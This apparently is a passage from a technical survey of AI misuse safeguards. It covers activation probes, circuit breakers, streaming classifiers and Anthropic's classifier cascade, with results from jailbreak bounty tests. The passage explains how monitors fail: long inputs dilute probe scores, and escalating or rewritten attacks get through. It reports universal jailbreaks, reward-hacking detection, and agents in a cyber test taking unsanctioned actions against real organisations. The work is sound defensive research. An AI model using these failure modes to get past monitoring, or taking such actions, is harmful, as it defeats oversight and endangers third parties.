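In the first row, the third token alone would give a probability of 0.99, but the scores of its neighbours bring the average below zero, so the response continues. In the second row, no single score is as high, but all four are positive, so the probe flags the text. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the fixed window. It mixes each new score with the previous average, so the software stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

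The second change gives each position its own weight in the loss:

gₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (the sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

L = the sum over all positions of gₜ × (the loss at position t)

The constant τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. If an exchange has averaged scores of −3, −1 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.2%, 1.8% and 98%. If the exchange is harmful, training does almost nothing to raise the low scores at the first two positions, where the text may well have been harmless. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm at the third position, and training strongly lowers that score. Weighting by a score's absolute value would not work, because it would penalize confident and correct "harmless" readings early in an exchange that later turns harmful.

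Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The classifiers' training data included no exchanges from these people. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

When the probe read activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Every probe that read fewer layers did worse. Each of the two training changes lowered the attack success rate on its own, and using both lowered it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. Scoring each exchange by the highest reading so far matches how a streaming safeguard behaves, but it did worse, possibly because the probe then learns from only one token in each exchange.

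The probe let fewer attacks through than a small external classifier, and nearly matched a Claude Haiku 4.5 classifier three times that size. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the external classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone. Anthropic's production system, covered in the next section, uses this finding.

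The 1.4% figure may be somewhat too low, because the test counts an attack as stopped if the probe flags it at any point, even after harmful text has appeared. The researchers also cut every context to at most 20,000 tokens, which is shorter than many agent runs, and they tested conversations about weapons rather than sequences of tool calls.

### Reading harmful states compared with rerouting them

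Probes and circuit breakers can learn from the same examples, so they can be compared directly. In 2024, Zou and colleagues trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network with two hidden layers, to distinguish activations from their circuit breaker set and their retain set. Each probe read a single layer of the model, and the software replaced the response with a refusal as soon as the probe flagged a token.

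To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each probe's threshold so that it refused about as many of 500 harmless English requests from WildChat as the rerouted model did. The attack figures below are averages over five conditions, one of which used plain harmful requests.

| Model and safeguard | Harmless WildChat requests refused | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 2.0% | 80.6% |
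| Mistral-7B with linear probe | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B with neural-network probe | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 3.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3-8B with linear probe | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with neural-network probe | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 6.2% | 3.1% |

Both kinds of probe removed most of the successful attacks, but rerouting did better on average. The gap was small on Mistral, where the neural-network probe beat rerouting in two of the five conditions. On Llama, rerouting let through less than half as many attacks. Rerouting also nearly tripled the share of harmless requests that Llama refused (the WildChat column), an effect that general ability tests do not measure. That share was still well below the 20.6% that Zou and colleagues measured for Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time.

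The comparison may make the probes look better than they are. Zou and colleagues point out that the attacker did not know about the probe or optimize against it, and they expect adversarial attacks to defeat probes easily in general. But these were simple probes that read one layer and reacted to single tokens, and Cunningham and colleagues later got clear gains from reading every layer and averaging over neighbouring tokens. The 2024 result therefore does not settle which approach is stronger today. A developer can also use both, since a probe can monitor a rerouted model.

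### Why long inputs hide harmful passages

A probe produces one score per token, and these scores have to be combined into a decision. The obvious method, averaging them over the whole text, fails when the text is long. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score 5, while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 2 and the probe flags it. With the same passage in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.97 and the probe misses it.

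Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had already run into this problem in an earlier study of prompts, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They found that a probe with plain averaging did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. When they used the highest value of a moving average instead, the same kind of probe outperformed a classifier that took about 2% as much compute to run as the guarded model.

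At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on far longer texts in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard for any classifier to identify because they resemble those of security professionals and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming questions. To make long test prompts, the researchers surrounded short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

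One existing design, the attention probe, learns which tokens to take seriously. A small neural network first converts each token's activation into a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. A learned vector q then sets the token's weight, and a second learned vector v sets its score:

score = (the sum of e^(q · yⱼ) × (v · yⱼ) over all tokens) / (the sum of e^(q · yⱼ) over all tokens)

The probe has several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and adds up their results. This works well on short prompts, but each head divides a fixed total weight among all the tokens. Suppose ten harmful tokens each get 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. Among 100 ordinary tokens, they get 91% of the total weight, but among 900,000 they get about 0.1%. Training only on short prompts does little to push the probe toward a more extreme ratio.

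Kramár and colleagues replaced the average over the whole prompt with a maximum, in two different ways. In the design they call MultiMax, each head finds the single highest-scoring token in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maxima. In the other, the "max of rolling means" probe, each head slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computes the attention-weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result. The four scores from the earlier example show the difference, here with a window of two tokens and equal weights:

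| How the probe combines the scores | −3, −3, 5, −3 | The same four, then 996 more scores of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | −1 | −2.99 |
| Highest average of two neighbours | 1 | 1 |
| Highest single score | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum, extra harmless text no longer hides a high score, but a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. The rolling window reduces this risk because one token can't produce a high score without support from its neighbours. Anthropic's probe averages over 16 tokens for the same reason.

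A third design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at using maxima. The final design scales each token's features up or down with learned gates, then takes the highest and lowest values of each feature across the prompt. The search used some long prompts to compare candidates, so the final design's results on long prompts are less independent than those of the other designs.

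### Results by type of input

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. In the table, "escalating conversations" start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns, "known jailbreaks" are published ways of getting past safeguards, and "rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another model disguised. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

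| Classifier | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Escalating conversations missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
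| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The plain average missed nearly every long harmful prompt, and the attention probe missed almost nine in ten. The paper attributes the attention probe's trouble with long prompts to false alarms, but its figures show no false alarms there and many misses. The highest moving average had low miss rates but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about computer security. The max of rolling means kept both kinds of error low on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments because its overall lead over the older designs was statistically clear. They rejected a variant with a slightly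 lower overall error because its margin of uncertainty was far larger. The differences among the best designs were not statistically clear.

The new designs solved the length problem much better than the other problems. The chosen probe still missed about a quarter of the escalating conversations and more than two fifths of the rewritten attacks. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on both kinds of input but still missed about a fifth of the rewritten attacks, so the difficulty is not limited to probes.

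Combining scores in a better way helps only if some of them are high. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a long, harmless-looking conversation shifted the activations of a harmful answer towards those of harmless text. If that happens to every token in the answer, taking the maximum score will not recover the signal. This could explain the misses on escalating conversations, though Kramár and colleagues did not test for it.

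The researchers conclude that a probe's ability to cope with varied inputs depends on both its design and its training data. Adding long prompts to the training data of the attention probe in the table cut its misses on long harmful prompts from 87.9% to 1.3%. It also made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the memory of the training hardware. The max of rolling means came close to the same result without any long training examples, so a better design can largely replace extra data for handling long prompts.

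That may not be true of escalating conversations. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones, so more examples might help, but the study did not test this. Design also mattered little when the test inputs resembled the training data. On a set of public classification tasks of that kind, the ordinary attention probe did as well as AlphaEvolve's design.

These findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect attempts at cyber misuse. The error rates above come from prepared test sets, not the live service.

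Neither the Google study nor the Anthropic study tested a probe on new text written after a very long history, which is what an agent produces late in a long run. Kramár and colleagues at Google tested probes on very long prompts but not on unfinished responses, while Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a probe on unfinished responses but not beyond 20,000 tokens. Averaging over 16 tokens should avoid the dilution problem, since each reading covers only recent text. But one high reading anywhere stops the response, so the probe in effect takes a maximum over the whole run, and its false alarms would probably become more frequent as the run grows. Tool results reach the model as input, so Google's approach could be used to check each new file or web page before the agent acts on it.

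### Reading the reasoning before the answer

If the agent in the repository example uses a reasoning model, the model might write several hundred words of reasoning at step 5 before it proposes the upload, and a probe could raise an alarm during that time. A monitor could also read the reasoning as text, but the text doesn't always match what the model does next.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a scoring rule as written without doing what its developers wanted. They took three models with seven or eight billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, and fine-tuned one version of each on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions.

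The monitor passes each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents it as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A linear classifier for each layer then estimates the probability that the activation came from the version trained to hack. The monitor averages these probabilities over the tokens in the reasoning, or in the answer if there is no reasoning, and then over the layers. It flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

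The researchers tested the monitor on model versions that were not used to train it. Between 5% and 90% of these versions' training data consisted of reward-hacking examples. The researchers compared the monitor's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, using the F1 score. This score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks the monitor finds, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, but they come from answers written without any reasoning.

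The monitor's training labels record which version of the model wrote each token, not whether the response was a hack, so the monitor may partly be detecting general effects of the fine-tuning. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it detects more than that, but GPT-4o's judgments are only approximate.

When the models did reason, for between 64 and 512 tokens, the timing of the signal depended on the model. Llama's scores were high early on and then declined, Qwen's rose towards the end, and Falcon's pattern depended on how much of the training data showed reward hacking. A fixed early check that suits Llama could therefore miss Qwen's signal. The version of the monitor that Wilhelm and colleagues tested bases its decision on the average score over all the reasoning, so it could hold back an answer but not interrupt the reasoning.

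Some evidence suggests that a probe can predict an unsafe answer before the model finishes reasoning. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tried to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be unsafe. A linear probe on the model's activations did significantly better than people, language models and text classifiers that read the reasoning. It also performed well with only the early part of the reasoning.

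How the probe combines its readings matters as much here as it did for long prompts. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful case scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Reading only the last token gave 72.0% on average. Averaging over the tokens gave 91.3%, and taking maxima gave 92.5%. Language models that read the written reasoning scored between 66.0% and 87.8%, depending on which model did the reading and which was being tested.

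The single-token readings were unstable, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1. To get a steadier signal, Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a small neural network to turn each activation into features, and keep each feature's highest value so far. A final classifier scores these maxima after every token. The score can still fall as the reasoning continues, because high values on some features count as evidence of harmlessness.

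The probe performs worse than its average results suggest in the cases where it would be most useful. In 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset, the written reasoning did not match the harmfulness of the final answer, so a monitor that reads only the text is likely to fail. With a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, the probe caught only about 40% of these cases, though that still makes it a useful addition to reading the text.

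The probes also transferred poorly to some new data. A probe trained on one collection of harmful and harmless prompts and tested on another scored 30.7% on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, well below chance. The researchers then trained a second classifier on how the probe's output changed over time, including its trend, peaks and variability. This raised the result to 80.2% without any examples from the new collection, and to 93.3% with them. Some of these measurements compare the beginning, middle and end of the reasoning, so the second classifier can act only after the reasoning ends, before the model answers.

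Developers can also train the model to make its reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training helped a linear probe predict from partial reasoning whether the model would go on to respond safely. The probe improved on all three safety tests, even though it read only the last token of the partial reasoning, an approach that did worst in the comparison by Chrabąszcz and colleagues. Unsafe behaviour fell on two of the tests and stayed about the same on the third. Unlike ordinary probing, this method has the practical disadvantage that the developer must retrain the model as well as the probe.

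## Streaming classifiers that judge an unfinished response

A streaming classifier is a separate language model, usually smaller than the one it guards, that scores a response as it is generated. The surrounding software can use these scores to stop the response partway through. The classifier works from the text, so unlike a probe, it doesn't need access to the guarded model's activations.

Earlier moderation classifiers read only finished responses, so operators had to either show the text as the model wrote it or make every user wait until the whole response had been checked. If they showed it immediately and withdrew it later, the user might already have read the harmful part. A streaming classifier avoids both problems, but it has to judge a response before it is finished.

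### What the classifier has to go on at each token

*FreoStream* (2026) gives a general definition. Let x be the user's request and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on the tokens of the response. At step t, the classifier receives x and the tokens from y₁ to yₜ, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. The first unsafe verdict ends the response. Many classifiers return a probability of harm, pₜ, instead of a verdict. With a threshold τ, the rule becomes:

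stop at the first token t for which pₜ ≥ τ

The classifier reads from left to right, so it can store its computations for earlier tokens and process only the newest one. This takes much less computation than rereading the whole text after every token. The classifier scores one token while the guarded model computes the next, so it delays the response only if it is slower than the model.

Designs differ in when they score the response and how they use the score. *PGuard* (2026) has a separate threshold for each category of harm, and lets the operator decide whether a flag interrupts the response, steers it or only produces a report. *SentGuard* (2026) scores the response at the end of each sentence, because a fragment of a sentence often means little by itself. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false alarm rate of 7.41%. The user sees each sentence only after the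 classifier has passed it, which adds a short delay.

Whatever unit of text it judges, a streaming classifier can stop a response too early or too late. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If the classifier stops the response there, it may cut off a legitimate answer, but if it waits for more evidence, the user may see part of the procedure. Streaming adds these two timing errors to the usual false alarms and misses.

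Ordinary tests can miss bad timing because they record only whether the classifier flagged a response at some point. They count a stop as a success even if it came late, or if it came before anything harmful appeared in a response that would have turned harmful later.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) compared the points at which three classifiers intervened in 300 responses with the first harmful token in each, as marked by human annotators. Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B often intervened near the beginning of the response, before the harmful part. The third classifier, which the paper proposes, intervened closer to the marked tokens. The sample contained only responses in which the harmful part was easy to locate, so the test provides little evidence about borderline cases.

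### Counting flagged tokens

SCM-7B is a version of the Streaming Content Monitor, which Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Judgment to Interference*. To train it, they needed a label for every token. Labelling by hand would have been slow, so they had a language model mark the harmful sentences in about 29,000 responses. Software then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful and left out function words such as prepositions. This method is imprecise because it also labels harmless nouns in those sentences as harmful.

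The monitor scores each token using the request and the response so far. During training, a second scorer judges the complete response, and an extra loss ties the two together:

L_logic = −ln(1 − c_whole + c_whole × c_max)

Here c_whole is the probability that the complete response is harmful, and c_max is the highest score of any single token. If c_whole is 0.9 and c_max is 0.1, the loss is −ln(0.19), or 1.66. If c_max rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. This trains the token scorer to give at least one token a high score in every harmful response. The loss hardly penalizes a high token score in a harmless response. It is only 0.01 when c_whole is 0.1 and c_max is 0.9. Training therefore relies mostly on the token labels to prevent false alarms.

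After training, the operator needs only the token scorer. The software flags each token that scores above a threshold and stops the response once it has flagged k tokens, which don't have to be adjacent. With k = 3, for example, a response with flags on tokens 12, 40 and 41 ends at token 41. In the tests, a higher k raised the share of correct flags from about 84% to 98% but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%.

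Training on unfinished text greatly reduced false alarms. A seven-billion-parameter classifier trained on complete responses flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it could read them to the end, but 36.8% when it was applied token by token. The monitor of the same size, trained on unfinished text, flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 2.8% of harmful ones.

On average, the monitor intervened after processing only 18% of a response. Li and colleagues present this as a strength, which it is when the harm had already begun. Harmful words are spread fairly evenly through the responses in their data, so an early stop can often be correct. However, the timing test in *NExT-Guard* suggests that some of these stops came too soon.

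The counting rule would also be more likely to stop a harmless agent run the longer it gets, because the count never resets. Suppose harmless text triggers a flag once in 5,000 tokens on average and k is 5. A 500-token answer would almost never reach five flags. A 50,000-token run would average ten, and if the flags were independent, the rule would stop about 97% of harmless runs of that length. The monitor's training inputs had at most 4,096 tokens, too few for this problem to show. An operator could reset the count at each step, or count only flags that are close together.

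### Judging the answer instead of the question

A classifier that reads both the request and the response can reach a high test score while making little use of the response. Lenin and colleagues found this in the first version of their classifier, HaloGuard 2.0, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their initial training data, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so a classifier could lower its loss by deciding from the request alone.

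To test for this shortcut, the researchers built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but one turns harmful partway through and the other never does. A classifier that works as intended flags only the harmful one.

| What the first version flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful response (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both responses | 45.8% |
| Neither response | 40.4% |
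| Only the harmless response | 0% |

In the last row, the classifier never flagged the harmless response in a pair while passing the harmful one. A classifier that read the responses badly would sometimes make that mistake, so this one's decisions must have depended on the request, which both responses shared. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

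The remedy was a second training set of 106,043 responses, in which every harmless response has a harmful counterpart. Both responses in a pair answer the same request in similar vocabulary and at similar length, and the same language model wrote both, so that writing style would not reveal the label. About half of the harmful responses open with harmless text. The researchers generated the harmless and harmful parts separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began, and they gave the tokens around that point extra weight in the loss. The harmful counterparts proved necessary, because an earlier attempt that relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding them halved the false alarm rate but also lowered the share of harmful responses caught by 17 percentage points.

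The retrained model did worse than the first version on ordinary benchmarks because no single threshold on its scores separated harmful from harmless responses as cleanly as before. Lenin and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the two models and released the averaged model.

HaloGuard stops a response under either of two conditions:

pₜ ≥ 0.975, or both pₜ₋₁ ≥ 0.70 and pₜ ≥ 0.70

| Scores of successive tokens | Result |
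|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.30, 0.85 | Continues: no score reaches 0.975, and no two neighbours both reach 0.70 |
| 0.20, 0.72, 0.75 | Stops at the third token |
| 0.98 | Stops at the first token |

The second condition ignores isolated spikes and catches text that gradually becomes harmful. The first is meant to catch very short harmful answers, which would end before a rule that averages many tokens could react. Few benchmarks contain such answers, so a rule that misses all of them can still score well.

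The researchers tested both versions on 12,347 responses from six English benchmarks. The first row shows the average F1 score across the benchmarks, where 100 is perfect.

| Measure | First version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| False alarm rate | 23.0% | 14.3% |
| Miss rate | 30.2% | 19.5% |

The best competing streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, scored 81.0. The best classifiers that read the complete response reached 83.6, the same as HaloGuard, though they have about five to ten times as many parameters. Results varied widely between benchmarks. HaloGuard missed 30.1% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest, which includes many adversarial requests, and flagged 27.0% of the harmless ones in Aegis 2.0.

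These scores are probably somewhat too high. The researchers chose the two thresholds on the same benchmarks, although choosing them on one half and testing on the other lowered the average only to 83.3. They also designed the second training set partly around the first version's mistakes on these benchmarks, though they kept the test responses out of it.

Timing improved less than overall accuracy. In an earlier round of the work, the retrained model alone detected 72.6% of the points at which a response turned harmful. Averaging it with the first version lowered that to 47.6% but raised the average F1 from 76.3 to 81.0. An operator who mainly wants to stop harm early might reasonably prefer the retrained model alone, despite its lower F1. Even a correct stop comes after some harmful tokens, so Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text before display when the potential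 harm is severe.

### Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers

The best-documented series of streaming classifiers comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what content the system permits and forbids. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and developers can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples.

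The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt before the model answered, and the other read the answer as it appeared, without the prompt. HaloGuard's labels mark text as harmful from the point where the harm begins. Anthropic's output classifier instead learned to predict, from an unfinished answer, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If sₜ is the raw score after token t, training used

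pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

ω starts at 0, which keeps early training stable, and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If three tokens score 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the maximum so far is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The third token's lower score does not reduce the maximum, just as the software cannot reverse a decision to stop.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and paid for successes. Participants were trying to find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, none of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable in practice because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

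A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5% and was far less disruptive. It raised refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether this version stopped answers early enough. It blocked 96.7% of 10,000 automated attempts. For answers blocked by the output classifier, the researchers cut the text at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the remaining text. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, harmful text had already got through. The system failed to block another 3.3% of attempts, though some of those answers may have been harmless. Late stops therefore made up at least a quarter of the cases where harmful text got through.

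Stopping a response also depends on the software that cuts it off. During the prototype test, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. One report that relied on this error at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

The input classifier accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time without classifiers, 2% with the input classifier alone and 0.5% with both. Relying mainly on the input classifier suits a chatbot, where the prompt usually shows what the user wants. It would work less well for an agent whose run turns harmful long after a harmless request.

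### Reading the answer together with its question

Further testing at Anthropic showed that attackers could get harmful content past two classifiers that each checked only one side of the conversation. An answer can look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which first scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the answer in small batches of tokens together with the prompt. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

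The systems were compared by their number of high-risk vulnerabilities. Testers received eight harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading program compared each answer with a list of the key points that an unguarded model would give. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions and each of those answers earned at least half of the unguarded model's score.

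Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate per attempt. Classification took 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier

A cascade reduces the compute this takes. A small classifier scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

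In Anthropic's first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole cascade. Much of the saving came from the newer version of the large classifier, which used only a third as much compute as the single exchange classifier even when run alone.

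With most of the remaining cost in the first stage, the obvious next step was a cheaper first stage. The production system uses the linear probe from the previous section. The probe monitors every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the system combines the raw scores of both, since the two tend to make different mistakes:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

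Suppose the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of harm of 0.33. If the classifier's score is 3, the combined score is 2.45 and the probability is 0.92.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a safeguard would do without letting it act. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in every 110 that the probe had escalated.

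| System | Model it protected | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
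| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute required has clearly fallen by a large amount. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.0.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87% from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Compared with the 0.073% that separate classifiers produced on production traffic, the drop is about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

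### How much the vulnerability counts can show

All four rates are based on few vulnerabilities. If the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier were equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of their 15 combined vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The evidence of a real difference is stronger when the three later systems, which all use the whole exchange, are combined. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. This estimate is rough because it treats attempts as independent, while a single tester makes many related ones. The ranking of the three later systems is uncertain.

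The tests also used different protected models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. Before testing the two cascades, they replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave testers practice questions with grading lists. Some of these changes probably made the later tests harder to withstand. If so, the newer systems improved more than the table shows. Testers made the fewest attempts against the production system, so they had less chance to find its weaknesses.

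Two further findings suggest that the table is not a good measure of what determined experts can do. First, no one in the paid programme found a jailbreak that got the cascade without probes to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Second, Sharma and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of their 2025 prototype, but Anthropic's later summary mentions one from a bounty programme on the first generation. The two statements may refer to different rounds of testing.

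### Tool calls, code and cyber tasks

All the tests so far used conversations, and the Anthropic tests covered only questions about weapons. Sharma and colleagues list other kinds of deployment as an open question. The average response had 607 tokens in the Claude.ai traffic they sampled to estimate costs, and an agent can write that much in a few steps. HaloGuard is further from agent use. Lenin and colleagues trained it on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. It scores longer responses in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, which together cover about twice that length. They exclude tool calls and written reasoning from its scope.

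Late detection, one of the two streaming errors, should matter less for tool calls than for prose. Harmful prose can do damage as soon as someone reads it, even if the classifier stops the response partway through. A tool call does nothing until it is complete and the software runs it, so a classifier that reacts halfway through a harmful call can still prevent the action.

A bigger difficulty is that the classifier doesn't read tool results. In the repository example, even an exchange classifier would be unlikely to flag the upload call, because the evidence that the file contains passwords is in the tool result from step 4. An operator could include tool results in the classifier's input, but the input would then grow with every step, and most of it would be harmless text that no user wrote.

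AI companies have extended the same kind of safeguard to cyber misuse, where agents write and run code. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, probes monitor that model for cyber misuse, and Anthropic also restricts who may use it. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, describes a two-stage system for the later Claude Opus 5 that closely resembles the production cascade. A probe reads the activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model classifier. The system lets users search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often part of an attack.

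Anthropic's documents give some idea of how much these safeguards limit a model's capabilities. *Claude Fable 5* describes two configurations of the same model weights, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, which has additional safeguards, for general release. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when its classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, when they do. The system card for Opus 4.8 reports a smaller effect. Anthropic found that model somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests when both ran without safeguards, and about equal to it with them.

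These comparisons show that the safeguards reduce a model's performance on cyber tests, but not how much of the lost performance was harmful, because attackers and legitimate security testers use many of the same skills. No one in these comparisons tried to get around the classifiers.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic settings with many turns, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

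This is the most direct evidence on agents, and it is discouraging, but it concerns OpenAI's safeguards as a whole. The two accounts do not separate the classifiers from the model's own refusals, so we cannot tell from them which part failed. The six hours are also hard to compare with the 30 hours that the one successful tester needed against Anthropic's production system, because the questions, testers and standard of success all differed.

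The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, which a working safeguard would have to catch. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had run GPT-5.6 Sol with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, so the incident cannot show whether they would have stopped those two actions.

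## Monitors that check each tool call before it runs

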